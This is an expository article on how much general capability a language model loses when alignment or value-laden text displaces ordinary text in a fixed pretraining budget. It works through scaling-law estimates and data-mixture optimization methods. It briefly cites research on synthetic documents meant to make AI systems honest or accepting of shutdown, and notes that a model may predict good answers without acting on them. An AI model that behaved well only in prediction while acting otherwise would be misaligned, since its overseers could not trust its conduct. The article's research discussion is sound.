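# The capability cost of value-laden text in a fixed pretraining budget

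## Token budgets, data mixtures and value-laden text

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous but limited body of writing, much of it from the web. Some researchers propose including writing that teaches values or safe conduct, so that the finished model will, for example, be honest or decline to help with a crime. If this writing replaces text that would have taught mathematics, programming or facts, the model may end up less capable, and a developer who accepts that loss may fall behind competitors who do not. The size of the loss depends on how much of this writing is added, at what stage of training, and what it replaces.

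### Tokens and the stages of training

Developers measure text in tokens. A token is a short string of characters, often a common word or a piece of a longer one. Before training begins, software splits every document into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, whose size varies between models. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence gave the smallest of the six models in its *K2-Horizon* report (2026) a vocabulary of about 64,000 tokens and the others about 250,000. The same page of text takes more tokens with the smaller vocabulary, so token counts from two developers are only roughly comparable.

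At each step of training, the model processes a batch of tokens. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the token that came next in the text slightly more probable. The token budget of a run is the number of tokens in each batch times the number of steps. The K2-Horizon model with 7 billion parameters was trained on 19.9 million tokens a step for 1.1 million steps, or 21.9 trillion tokens.

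The first and longest stage is pretraining, which gives a model most of its knowledge and its general command of language. The largest K2-Horizon model, with 375 billion parameters, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. Midtraining continued the same task, predicting the next token, on about 1.9 trillion more tokens from more carefully chosen and often longer documents. Post-training then turned the model into a usable assistant. For this stage, the K2 Team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded, and finished with 330 billion tokens of worked demonstrations. A model that has not yet been post-trained is called a base model.

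Midtraining has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) offers a working definition of it as a phase shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning that uses more specialized text mixed with some general pretraining text. Academic experiments keep these proportions at a much smaller scale. For example, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used 500 billion tokens for pretraining, 50 billion for midtraining and about 4 billion for the first part of post-training to study how writing about AI affects model behavior.

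A model that trains on new material tends to lose some of what it learned before. Developers counter this by mixing in replay data, which is ordinary text from an earlier stage of training. Replay also uses up the token budget. In one variant, Tice and colleagues trained a finished base model on 500 million tokens of new documents about well-behaved AI and 500 million tokens of replay from midtraining, so replay doubled the training required.

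That same dose can be a large or tiny percentage, depending on the total it is compared with. The 500 million tokens made up half of the short extra stage. They made up 1 percent of midtraining in another variant, which spread them through that stage, and about 0.09 percent of everything the base model had trained on.

### Why the budget is fixed

For a given model, each additional token takes about the same amount of computation, so a fixed budget buys a roughly fixed number of tokens. A complete run in *Alignment Pretraining* took roughly 20,000 GPU hours, which Tice and colleagues price at $35,000. A longer run also ties up a cluster of machines for longer, when other projects could use them. Developers have to choose the length early because several training settings, including how strongly the algorithm pulls parameters toward zero, depend on the planned number of tokens. The K2 Team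 chose such settings from small trial runs before committing to the large ones.

Good text is also in short supply. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, began with 1.6 trillion tokens of raw web pages and had 200 billion left after cleaning and removing duplicates. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, cite estimates that web text grows by about 3 percent a year while the computation that developers use for pretraining grows fourfold. A developer that runs short can repeat its existing text or use a language model to write more. The K2 Team did the latter, and about 10 trillion tokens of its pretraining data are synthetic.

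Developers choose the token budget. An older rule of thumb held that about 20 tokens per parameter made the best use of a given amount of computation. Developers now go far past that because, as *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains, a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to operate afterwards. The 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model was trained on more than 3,000 tokens per parameter. A developer could therefore nearly always make a run 1 percent longer to fit in extra documents, but it could equally use that 1 percent for more code.

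### Data mixtures

A data mixture is the division of the token budget among kinds or sources of text. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey of the field, define it as a list of shares k₁, k₂, …, kₙ, one for each source, where no share is negative and

k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ = 1.

With a budget of D tokens, source i supplies kᵢ × D tokens. If the source contains fewer tokens than that, the run repeats it. For example, a run that allots 5 billion tokens to a collection of 1 billion goes through the collection five times.

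Because the shares sum to one, raising any of them lowers at least one other, and the effect on the model's capabilities depends a good deal on which. Suppose a developer with a budget of 500 billion tokens gives 1 percent, or 5 billion, to text about values. If every other source shrinks in proportion, each keeps 99 percent of its tokens. If all 5 billion come out of code, and code made up a tenth of the budget, then code falls from 50 billion tokens to 45 billion and the model trains on 10 percent less of it. If they come out of advertising pages that the filters missed, the model may lose no capability.

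Developers already make such trades for reasons unrelated to values. Partway through pretraining its largest model, the K2 Team raised the share of web text and moved weight from source code to text containing reasoning about code. Chen and colleagues call a mixture static if it stays the same for the whole run and dynamic if it changes.

### Normative content, found and written

Normative content is text that states, argues for or depicts values or right conduct. Some of it is already on the web or in books. People write the rest for training, or have a language model write it. The examples below are invented.

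| Origin | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Ethics | An encyclopedia entry on Kant's argument against lying |
| Found | Religion | A sermon on forgiving debts |
| Found | Law | A court ruling on a driver's duty of care to pedestrians |
| Found | Literature | A novel about a thief who gives himself up to save an innocent man |
| Found | Advice | A column on owning up to a mistake at work |
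| Written for training | Story of well-behaved AI | A news-style article about an AI system that reported an error in its own test results |
| Written for training | Document about a developer's constitution | An essay on why a developer wants its model to accept being shut down |
| Written for training | Refusal dialogue | A request for help with forging a prescription, followed by a polite refusal |
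| Written for training | Moral lesson | A short lesson on why spreading rumors hurts people |
| Written for training | Inserted reflection | A first-person objection to fraud in the middle of a web page that promotes a scam |

Found text comes with the web crawl, so nobody has to add it. To estimate how much there is of each kind, Wettig and colleagues had a large language model sort web pages into 24 topics, trained a small classifier to imitate its choices, and ran the classifier over their 200-billion-token corpus. Literature, a category that includes philosophy, made up 4.9 percent of the tokens, religion and social life 4.8 percent each, crime and law 3.1 percent, and politics 7.9 percent. These topic labels are a poor measure of moral content, since a timetable of church services counts as religion and an essay on cheating in cycling counts as sport, but they give a rough sense of scale.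 At those proportions, a run of 500 billion tokens would contain about 24 billion tokens on religion alone, nearly five times the 5 billion that a 1 percent dose of specially written text would add.

Text written for training is smaller in volume and much more focused. Tice and colleagues had language models write documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes situation, with an account of which action it took and why it avoided the alternative. These documents take the form of research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction or plot summaries. For comparison, they also used whole works of public-domain fiction, including *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kindly AI. Most of a novel's tokens describe plot and scenery, so two collections of equal size can contain very different amounts of moral instruction.

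Researchers have applied the same approach to values other than good AI behavior. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) studies documents that encourage compassion for animals, written in the style of institutional reports and policy papers. The experimenters used these documents as raw training text, like any other web page, and compared them with question-and-answer pairs on similar topics.

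A developer's constitution is a written statement of the values and rules it wants its model to follow. Some developers and researchers train models on documents that explain the reasons behind such rules. Minder and colleagues instead had a language model read part of a web page and write a short first-person comment on it in light of the constitution, often citing one of the constitution's articles. They then inserted the comment at a random point in the page. The comments average 53 tokens and total about 2.7 billion tokens across 51.4 million pages, or 0.55 percent of the mix. An earlier training recipe, SafeLM, used refusal dialogues and moral lessons. According to Minder and colleagues, it also filtered web data, rephrased unsafe pages into safer ones and tagged harmful text with a special marker.

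### What the text costs

In a fixed token budget, normative content takes the place of other text. The displacement cost of that content is the capability the model loses as a result. It is an opportunity cost, and it depends entirely on what the other text would have been and how much the model still had to learn from it.

Interference cost is the capability lost because the added text itself changes the model for the worse. It can arise even when no other text is removed to make room. One possible mechanism is limited capacity, since parameters that come to encode a moral character may be unavailable for facts. Minder and colleagues suggest this could explain a small drop in some of their models, but say the drop could also be due to chance. Tice and colleagues point to another mechanism. Their web corpus had been heavily tuned against standard tests of ability, so almost any untuned addition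 might make a model do worse on them. Interference cost can also be negative, since a well-argued essay on medical ethics, for example, teaches some medicine and some reasoning.

Researchers often use the term "safety tax" for any loss of general capability caused by a safety measure. Tice and colleagues also include the effort of implementing the measure.

The expense of producing the text is separate from both of these because the developer pays it in money, and it does not itself reduce the model's abilities. It can be considerable. Tice and colleagues used six language models to write nearly 15 million documents, about 11 billion tokens. To write 2.7 billion tokens of inserted comments, the generating model had to read about 55 billion tokens of document excerpts, and people reviewed samples to refine the instructions. Minder and colleagues answer that text is becoming scarcer than computation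 and that large developers already generate synthetic data in bulk, and the 10 trillion tokens behind K2-Horizon support this. The expense reduces capability only if the developer generates the text with computation it had set aside for training, which shortens the training run.

### Adding tokens and swapping them

An experimenter can either add normative content to a run or substitute it for ordinary text. In the earlier example, the normative content is 1 percent of 500 billion tokens, or 5 billion. Adding it extends the run to 505 billion tokens and keeps all 500 billion tokens of ordinary text. Substituting it keeps the run at 500 billion tokens and leaves 495 billion tokens of ordinary text. The experimenter can measure displacement only by substituting, because adding removes no ordinary text.

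A little notation makes the difference exact. Let S(x, y) be a model's score on tests of ability after training on x billion tokens of ordinary text and y billion of normative content. Then:

- displacement cost = S(500, 0) − S(495, 0)
- interference cost = S(495, 0) − S(495, 5)
- total cost of the swap = S(500, 0) − S(495, 5)

The first two lines sum to the third. An experiment that adds tokens compares S(500, 0) with S(500, 5), which measures only interference. If the baseline also had 505 billion tokens, all of them ordinary, the comparison would measure displacement too, because it would then be a swap within a larger budget.

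Separating the two effects requires the run that stops at 495 billion tokens, which costs almost as much as the others. The effect of removing 1 percent of the ordinary text is also expected to be tiny, and it may be smaller than the chance variation between two runs of the same recipe. Tice and colleagues could not measure that variation in their own models because repeating the runs was too expensive. Scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and its amount of data, offer a cheaper way to estimate the effect of removing the text.

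Some published designs are hard to classify as additions or swaps. Tice and colleagues list their main model as 500 billion tokens of web text plus 5 billion of synthetic documents, which looks like an addition, but their training settings give the length of the stage as 500 billion. Their extra stage of a billion tokens is clearly an addition, since the baseline got no further training. In another model, they swapped the 9.3 percent of pretraining text flagged by a list of AI-related terms for repeats of the remaining text, so the 

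replacement contained nothing new.

In Minder and colleagues' experiments, the number of tokens a model processes differs from the number it learns from. Their filtered model keeps harmful documents in the batches, but the training algorithm ignores the model's predictions on them, so the model processes 500 billion tokens and learns from about 472 billion. Another variant introduces the inserted comments only near the end of pretraining. To learn from 2.7 billion tokens of comments, that model had to process the surrounding documents a second time, about 55 billion tokens, only as context, which made the computation about twenty times what the length of the comments alone would suggest.

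## What scaling laws imply about displaced tokens

If a developer replaces 1 percent of a run's ordinary text with value-laden text that teaches nothing else, the model learns about as much from the remaining ordinary text as it would from a run 1 percent shorter. Researchers have trained hundreds of small models on different amounts of text, and the trend across them can be used to estimate how much the missing 1 percent would have improved the model.

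### The formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the best-known formula of this kind to more than 400 training runs at DeepMind. The formula is usually called Chinchilla, after a model whose size they chose using their results.

The formula predicts a model's loss. At each token of a test text, the model gives some probability p to the token that really comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln p over all the tokens. Its unit is the nat, and lower is better. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the formula is

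L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size. The third, the data term, is the loss due to limited training, and it shrinks more and more slowly as D grows. With the model's size fixed, displacing text changes only the data term.

Suppose a fraction h of the tokens goes to text that teaches the model nothing about ordinary text. The useful tokens fall from D to D(1−h), and the data term becomes

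B/(D(1−h))^β = (B/D^β) × (1−h)^(−β)

For small h, (1−h)^(−β) is close to 1 + βh. The loss therefore rises by about

ΔL ≈ β × h × B/D^β

Hoffmann and colleagues give B as 410.7 and β as 0.28. For a run of 500 billion tokens, the data term is then about 0.22 nats, and displacing 1 percent of the tokens raises the loss by 0.28 × 0.01 × 0.22, or about 0.0006 nats. For a run of 15 trillion tokens, the data term is about 0.08 nats and the increase is about 0.0002 nats.

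A 0.0006-nat rise in loss is very small. It lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by 0.06 percent, for example from 20 to 19.988 percent. Displacing 10 percent of a 500-billion-token run would raise the loss by about 0.0065 nats, slightly more than ten times as much.

The increase in loss shrinks faster with scale if the developer adds a fixed number of tokens rather than a fixed percentage. Five billion tokens are 1 percent of the smaller run but only 0.03 percent of the larger one, where they would raise the loss by about 0.000008 nats, nearly 80 times less than in the smaller run. The formula does not predict whether five billion tokens would change the larger model's behavior as much.

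### How far to trust the constants

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI tried to reproduce the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the color of its dot. The printed constants fitted these runs badly, for two reasons. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The original team's fitting procedure had also stopped before reaching the best fit, which the team confirmed. The table applies the cost formula to the original constants, both rounded and unrounded, and to the refit.

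| Constants | B | β | Cost of 1% at 500 billion tokens | Cost of 1% at 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 410.7 | 0.28 | 0.00061 nats | 0.00024 nats |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.00054 nats | 0.00021 nats |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2,085 | 0.3658 | 0.00040 nats | 0.00012 nats |

B is five times larger in the refit, but the predicted increase in loss from displaced tokens is a third to a half smaller, because the larger β more than offsets the change in B. The refitted B is also very uncertain, with a standard error of about 1,300.

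The 15-trillion-token column is less reliable than the other because the original runs used between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, so 15 trillion is 30 times the largest. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) tested this kind of extrapolation. For each of four published sets of runs, they searched for other constants that fitted at least as well as those from the standard procedure, then compared the forecasts for runs with 300 times the computation of the largest run in the set. The most and least optimistic forecasts of the computation needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) likewise reports that the Chinchilla formula predicts the loss of larger runs poorly, and that the errors grow with the gap in computation.

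The proportional increase in the data term is more certain than the increase in nats. Displacing 1 percent of the tokens raises the data term by β percent, whatever the value of B, and estimates of β lie in a narrow range. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the true value of β is always one third. They derive this from the softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, and observe that the two Chinchilla fits, 0.28 and 0.37, fall on either side of it. In their account B still depends on the data and the model's design, so a developer would have to measure it. The figures in nats are therefore best read as showing the rough size of the effect, which is an increase in loss of well under a thousandth of a nat when 1 percent of the tokens in a large run are displaced.

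### Text that teaches more than values

All of this assumes that a normative token teaches the model nothing else. That is too pessimistic for most such text. A court ruling on a driver's duty of care also teaches grammar, some law and some physics of braking. Let r be the number of ordinary tokens that one normative token is worth, judged by the model's loss on ordinary text. The run then contains the equivalent of

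D(1−h) + r × hD = D(1 − h(1−r))

ordinary tokens, and the cost becomes

ΔL ≈ β × h(1−r) × B/D^β

With r = 0.5, a 1 percent share of a 500-billion-token run raises the loss by 0.0003 nats instead of 0.0006. With r = 1 the loss doesn't change, and with a higher r it falls. A negative r means the text does damage. In terms of the earlier distinction, the displacement cost is the increase in loss at r = 0, and the interference cost is −r times that amount. For an essay on medical ethics with r = 0.8, the negative interference cost would cancel four fifths of the displacement cost.

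No single r holds for all normative content. It falls as the dose grows, because the first few thousand refusal dialogues teach the model what a refusal looks like and the next million mostly add little new information. The value of r also depends on the test. Estimating it requires measuring every model's loss on the same ordinary text. Loss on the training data would be misleading, because text from a language model tends to be formulaic and easy to predict, so adding it can lower the average loss even if the model has learned nothing.

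Facts can also crowd each other out when tokens are plentiful. Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, showed this with invented phonebooks. They trained a model of 12.9 million parameters on two sets of 80,000 entries, each pairing a six-letter name with a 22-digit number. When the sets shared at most half their entries, a single model trained on both for the whole run recalled almost none of them accurately. Splitting the model partway through into copies that each specialized in one set gave far better recall. The Chinchilla formula cannot represent this kind of competition because it adds separate terms for model size and data. Random digits are close to the worst case, though. Most writing about values restates a modest number of ideas, which probably take up much less of a model's capacity.

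### Small shifts in a mixture

The value of r also depends on how much of a source the mixture already contains. Suppose a developer has found the shares that give the lowest loss, perhaps using small proxy models, and both code and law are among the sources. If moving a few tokens between code and law in either direction lowered the loss, these would not be the best shares. At the best mixture, one more token of law therefore lowers the loss by the same amount as one more token of code, and r = 1 for a small addition of either.

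In general, moving a share h of the budget from source j to source i changes the loss by

ΔL = h × (∂L/∂kᵢ − ∂L/∂kⱼ) + (terms in h²)

where each derivative is the change in loss per unit of extra share for that source. For two sources already in the best mixture, the bracket is zero and only the h² terms remain. If shifting 5 percent of the budget costs 0.01 nats, shifting 1 percent costs about a twenty-fifth of that, or 0.0004.

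The argument fails for a source whose best share is zero. The developer cannot take tokens away from it, so we know only that adding some would not lower the loss. The bracket is usually positive, so even the first token raises the loss and the total increase grows in proportion to h. Cutting the shift from 5 percent to 1 percent then reduces that increase only to a fifth of its size.

For most normative text found on the web, the best share of the training mixture is above zero. Religion and politics, for example, each made up several percent of the web corpus that Wettig and colleagues classified. If such shares are near the best, raising one by half a percentage point has almost no effect on capability. For documents written to teach an AI good conduct, the best share is more likely to be zero, at least for a developer who judges mixtures only by tests of mathematics and code. Any amount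 of such text would then reduce capability, but the reduction can still be small. As long as the text is merely useless and not harmful, it cannot raise the loss by more than removing the displaced tokens would, which is 0.0006 nats for 1 percent of a 500-billion-token run under the 2022 constants. A developer who also optimized for honest behavior might find that the best share was above zero.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, measured the full range of such a curve, but for mathematics rather than values. They trained 150-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens each, divided between ordinary web pages about mathematics and a collection of worked solutions. They measured loss on the solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

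| Share of worked solutions | Loss on GSM8K solutions (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.785 |
| 10% | 1.613 |
| 20% | 1.608 |
| 30% | 1.674 |
| 50% | 1.768 |
| 70% | 2.035 |
| 90% | 2.402 |
| 100% | 7.513 |

Near the best share, the loss barely changes. Reducing the share from 20 percent to 10 percent changed the loss by 0.005 nats, whereas reducing it from 10 percent to zero changed it by 0.172. But the test closely resembles the worked solutions, so the sweep shows how much of a specialized source helps with that specialty and doesn't measure the effect on the model's other abilities.

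Timing also changed the result. In a second series, Huang and colleagues kept the worked solutions at 20 percent of all tokens but varied when they introduced them. The loss was 1.744 when the solutions were present from the start, 1.853 when they were introduced after 6,000 of the 10,000 steps, and 2.411 when they made up all of the last 2,000 steps. Displacing the same number of tokens can therefore have quite different effects. Seto and colleagues found something related when they studied how to divide a budget between general and specialized training. Comparing the value of the next token in each kind of training did not lead to the best plan, which depended on the length of the whole run.

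### Repeated and scarce text

Repetition also contributes to the steep end of that curve. The collection of worked solutions held only 277 million tokens, so the model trained on nothing else went through it about 36 times. Its training loss fell to 0.2 while its loss on GSM8K kept rising, a sign that it was memorizing the solutions.

A repeated token is usually worth less than a new one, so the effect of displacing a token depends on whether it is a repeat. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, Chinchilla's training run went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but used only 13 percent of the available code from GitHub. A document that took tokens from Wikipedia would mostly have replaced repeats, while one that took them from GitHub would have replaced code the model had never seen.

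Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, built this into a scaling law for mixtures of one scarce source and one plentiful source. If a run makes p passes through a scarce source of U tokens, that source counts as

U × (1 + c(1 − e^(−(p−1)/c)))

new tokens, where c is a constant fitted to experiments. The first pass counts in full. After p passes, one more repeated token is worth e^(−(p−1)/c) of a new one. If c were 5, for instance, a repeat after the fifth pass would be worth about 45 percent of a new token. The law then multiplies the total by a second fitted constant, which is the worth of a scarce token relative to a plentiful one. That constant plays the same part as r, except that Sedova and colleagues measure worth by loss on the scarce subject and not on ordinary text.

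If each displaced token is worth only v new tokens, the reduction in capability scales with h(v−r) instead of h(1−r). At v = 0.45, a new normative document with r = 0.5 would slightly lower the model's general loss. Including normative content should therefore reduce capability less when a developer is running out of good text.

Two considerations limit this discount. First, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that repeated text loses little value over about four passes through a whole corpus. Liu and Gore go further, arguing that large runs may be short of training steps more than of unique text, so a model could keep improving by rereading a sufficiently varied corpus. If so, displacing a repeat reduces capability nearly as much as displacing a new token until the number of passes becomes large. Second, a developer can fill the space with new mathematics or code written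 by a language model, as the K2 Team did for trillions of tokens of its data. Normative content then displaces this new text instead of repeats.

Carefully written text about values may also be scarce. Sedova and colleagues ran more than 2,000 training runs, with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters, to find how many times a small collection can usefully be repeated. Their scarce sources included German, French and Swahili text, mathematics, scientific papers, and the best-rated slice of a web corpus. When mixed with plenty of other text, a small collection kept helping for 15 to 20 passes, far more than the four passes for a corpus repeated as a whole, because the new text from the plentiful source holds off memorization. The best number of passes rose with the length of the run and fell with the size of the model, but a wide range of repetition counts gave nearly the same loss.

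By that rule, a developer with 50 million tokens of normative text could repeat them 20 times to fill 1 billion tokens, or 0.2 percent of a 500-billion-token run. However, the models were small and were tested on how well they predicted more text of the same kind, not on whether they acted on it. Accepting somewhat lower quality for more variety also helped. When a web corpus was sorted by quality, training on the top 1 percent gave a loss of 2.80 after 30 billion tokens, while training on the much larger band between the 90th and 99th percentiles gave a lower loss of 2.33.

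None of these measurements covers general loss, the quantity the displacement formula describes, but another set of experiments did. The researchers pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens each, with between 0 and 5 percent of the budget going to one of three specialized collections: chemistry, music in written notation, or mathematical proofs. Each collection held about 300 million tokens, so a 5 percent share meant going through it about 33 times. Because the budget was fixed, the specialized tokens replaced an equal number of general ones.

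Loss on general web text barely changed when the specialized text made up 5 percent or less of the training tokens. This is consistent with the formula. Under the 2022 constants, displacing 5 percent of 200 billion tokens would raise loss by about 0.004 nats, even if the model learned nothing general from the specialized text. At 10 percent, general loss became noticeably worse. Displacement alone would have added only about 0.008 nats, so some of the damage may have been interference from reading the same collection more than 60 times.

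The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the specialized collection, including those that had never seen it in pretraining. Early exposure lowered the final loss on new text of the same kind by 2.0 percent for music, 1.5 percent for proofs and 0.8 percent for chemistry. The music model matched the best result of ordinary pretraining with 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens. Fine-tuning on chemistry also did less harm to general loss when the model had already trained on the material, because it had less left to learn. In this case, a swap that did almost no harm in pretraining left the fine-tuned model with better general loss than one pretrained without the swap. With a very small collection of 3 million tokens, long runs repeated the text so often that early exposure could make the final result worse.

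The results for music notation bear on how much capability a model would lose by training on texts about honesty, but they don't show that such texts would shape its conduct. Music notation looks very little like web text and teaches little about it, so it is a fairly demanding test of whether a few percent of unrelated material harms a model's general command of language.

### What an average can hide

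General loss is an average over every token in a test text, so a large decline in one narrow skill may barely change it. Suppose organic chemistry makes up 0.1 percent of the tokens. If the model's loss on those tokens rose by 0.5 nats, a severe decline, the average would rise by 0.0005 nats. Displacing 1 percent of a 500-billion-token run is estimated to raise general loss by about the same amount, so the average alone would not be enough to distinguish the two.

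The effect on a capability therefore depends on which text is displaced. In the earlier example where normative content displaced only code, code lost 10 percent of its tokens, compared with 1 percent if every source had shrunk in proportion. If the model learned programming only from code, its loss on code would rise about ten times as much as in the proportional case. In practice, the model also learns some programming from other text, which reduces the effect by an unknown amount.

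Lower loss does not guarantee better results on every test either. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an older DeepMind model four times its size that was trained on far less text. Chinchilla had lower loss on all 19 kinds of text they tested, from patents to film subtitles, and its average score on exams in 57 subjects was 7.6 percentage points higher. Yet it did worse in four subjects, including college mathematics, where it scored 32 percent against Gopher's 37, and judgments about moral scenarios, where it scored 36.5 percent against 40.2. Differences of a few points on a single exam may be chance, but differences of that size matter to a developer whose customers compare models on mathematics.

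## How mixture optimization decides what gets included

A developer whose customers compare models on mathematics can search for the data mixture that gives the best mathematics score. The search sets the share of every source, so the share of any normative content depends largely on what the score measures.

### The two-level problem

Chen and colleagues describe the search as one problem nested inside another. The inner problem is ordinary training. Given a list of shares k, the developer trains a model on text drawn in those shares and obtains the parameters θ(k):

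θ(k) = the θ that minimizes average loss on text drawn in shares k

The outer problem is to find the shares whose model does best on a validation score, which comes from text or questions kept out of training:

k* = the k that minimizes L_val(θ(k))

Training on essays about honesty makes a model better at predicting them, but this affects the choice of k only if it changes L_val. If L_val is the loss on code and mathematics, an essay on honesty counts only to the extent that it helps the model predict code and mathematics.

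Solving the outer problem directly would take a full training run for every candidate mixture, which is impractical. The alternative that needs the least compute is a fixed rule, such as giving every source an equal share or one proportional to its size. According to Chen and colleagues, such rules are still the usual starting point when money is short. The other methods estimate L_val(θ(k)) from something that takes less compute than a full run, usually a proxy model.

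### Searching with small models

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) used two models of 280 million parameters to choose the mixture for a model of 8 billion. It used the Pile, a public collection of 22 sources that includes web pages, court opinions, philosophy papers and code. The researchers first trained a reference model on the Pile's default shares. They then trained a proxy model and, at every step, measured how much worse it was than the reference model on each source. This gap, called the excess loss, is large where the reference model has learned the text, which shows that it can be learned, and the proxy has not yet learned it.

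After each step, Xie and colleagues multiplied the weight of each source by e^(excess loss) and rescaled the weights to sum to one. The weight of a source with an excess loss of 0.1 nats therefore grew by about 10 percent relative to that of a source with none. The final mixture was the average of the weights over the whole run.

This calculation uses no benchmarks, so a source's share depends on how slowly the proxy model learns it. The proxy would probably learn synthetic documents about well-behaved AI quickly, so they would get a small share regardless of how they affect a model's behavior.

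Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, used many more models, each of them tiny. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw 512 random mixtures of 17 sources from the Pile, and train a model of 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of each.
2. Measure each model's loss on a target text, in their case web pages.
3. Fit a regression that predicts this loss from the shares.
4. Use the regression to predict the loss for a very large number of new mixtures, and average the best 100. Predicting a million takes under ten seconds.

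The method relies on mixtures keeping the same ranking when the model gets larger and trains for longer. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained 64 models of 1 billion parameters, each on a different mixture of 25 billion tokens. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.97. The choice of mixture affected some skills more than others. The best and worst of the 64 models differed by 14.6 percentage points on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but by only 1.5 points on Social IQA, which tests understanding of everyday social situations.

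Liu and colleagues based the random mixtures on how many tokens each source has, so a source with less than 1 percent of the tokens would rarely get a large share. This is sensible, since such a source has too few tokens to fill a large share of a large run, but it leaves the regression with little evidence about a small collection of normative text.

A third method, the data mixing laws of Ye and colleagues, uses a fixed formula in place of a general-purpose regression. The loss on source i is

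Lᵢ(k) = cᵢ + aᵢ × exp(tᵢ₁k₁ + tᵢ₂k₂ + … + tᵢₙkₙ)

where the constants come from proxy runs and, with aᵢ positive, a negative tᵢⱼ means that more text from source j lowers the loss on source i. If essays on ethics help a model follow mathematical arguments, that benefit appears as a negative t between ethics and mathematics. The developer then picks the shares that minimize a weighted sum of the losses, w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the weights are typically equal. With ten sources, ethics would then make up a tenth of the target if the developer listed it as a source, and would almost certainly get a share. With a weight of zero it would get one only by helping with something else.

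*Chameleon* (2025) reports that fitting these laws requires training proxy models of four sizes on 20 mixtures each, and that this takes roughly a hundred times as much compute as its own single-proxy method. The original law also has no term for model size, so, as *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) points out, it needs further data to make predictions about larger models.

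### Cheaper searches

Recent methods cut the number of training runs. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, replaced most runs with averages of existing models. They trained a base model on 50 billion tokens of general text, then trained seven copies of it further, each on a different candidate dataset mixed half and half with general text. To imitate a model trained on a mix of 30 percent one dataset and 70 percent another, they averaged the parameters of the two matching copies with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. Averaging works only while the extra training changes the parameters slightly, and by their measure the change was about 10 percent.

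Testing one of these averaged models takes as much compute as training on 13 million tokens, so a developer can try many mixtures. To add ethics to the search, the developer would train one more copy, on 30 billion tokens in their most compute-efficient setting, and could then estimate the effect of any share of ethics text. Half of the 30 billion tokens would have to be text about ethics. This is demanding but feasible, since Tice and colleagues wrote about 11 billion tokens of synthetic documents.

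*FastMix* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the mixture while training a single proxy model. It draws equally from every source and multiplies each source's loss by its share of the mixture, which on average has the same effect as drawing text in proportion to the shares. Gradient descent can then adjust the shares as it does the model's parameters. A source's share rises if the parameter change it produces also lowers the validation loss, and falls if that change raises it.

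The method needs a score that varies smoothly. Tan and colleagues found that estimating gradients for all-or-nothing measures such as accuracy rarely worked, and they recommend using the loss on correct answers instead. A misalignment rate is also all-or-nothing, since the model either takes the bad action or does not. A developer who wanted to include behavior in the score would have to use the loss on examples of good answers, but a model can predict good answers well without acting on them.

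Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, treated the search as a problem that statisticians have long studied in food and chemistry, where an experimenter varies the proportions of a recipe. They reanalyzed the 512 runs of Liu and colleagues with the formula

loss = Σ βᵢkᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼkᵢkⱼ

The first sum adds up each source's separate contribution, and the second runs over pairs of sources. A negative βᵢⱼ means that sources i and j together give a lower loss than their separate contributions predict. Mao and Du also set most shares in the trial mixtures to zero, one half or one. In simulations, this gave rankings as good as the original's with about 25 percent fewer runs.

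| Method | Models trained for the search | Cost of the search | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoReMi, Xie and colleagues | 2 of 280 million parameters | 8% of the computation for the final 8-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy 6.5 points above the default mixture, and the default's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps |
| RegMix, Liu and colleagues | 512 of 1 million parameters | About 2% of the computation for one 1-billion-parameter model | Best of 64 mixtures at 1 billion parameters |
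| DeMix, Li and colleagues | 7 of 1.7 billion parameters | 212 billion tokens | Rankings about as accurate as those from 112 trained proxies, which cost 1,344 billion tokens |
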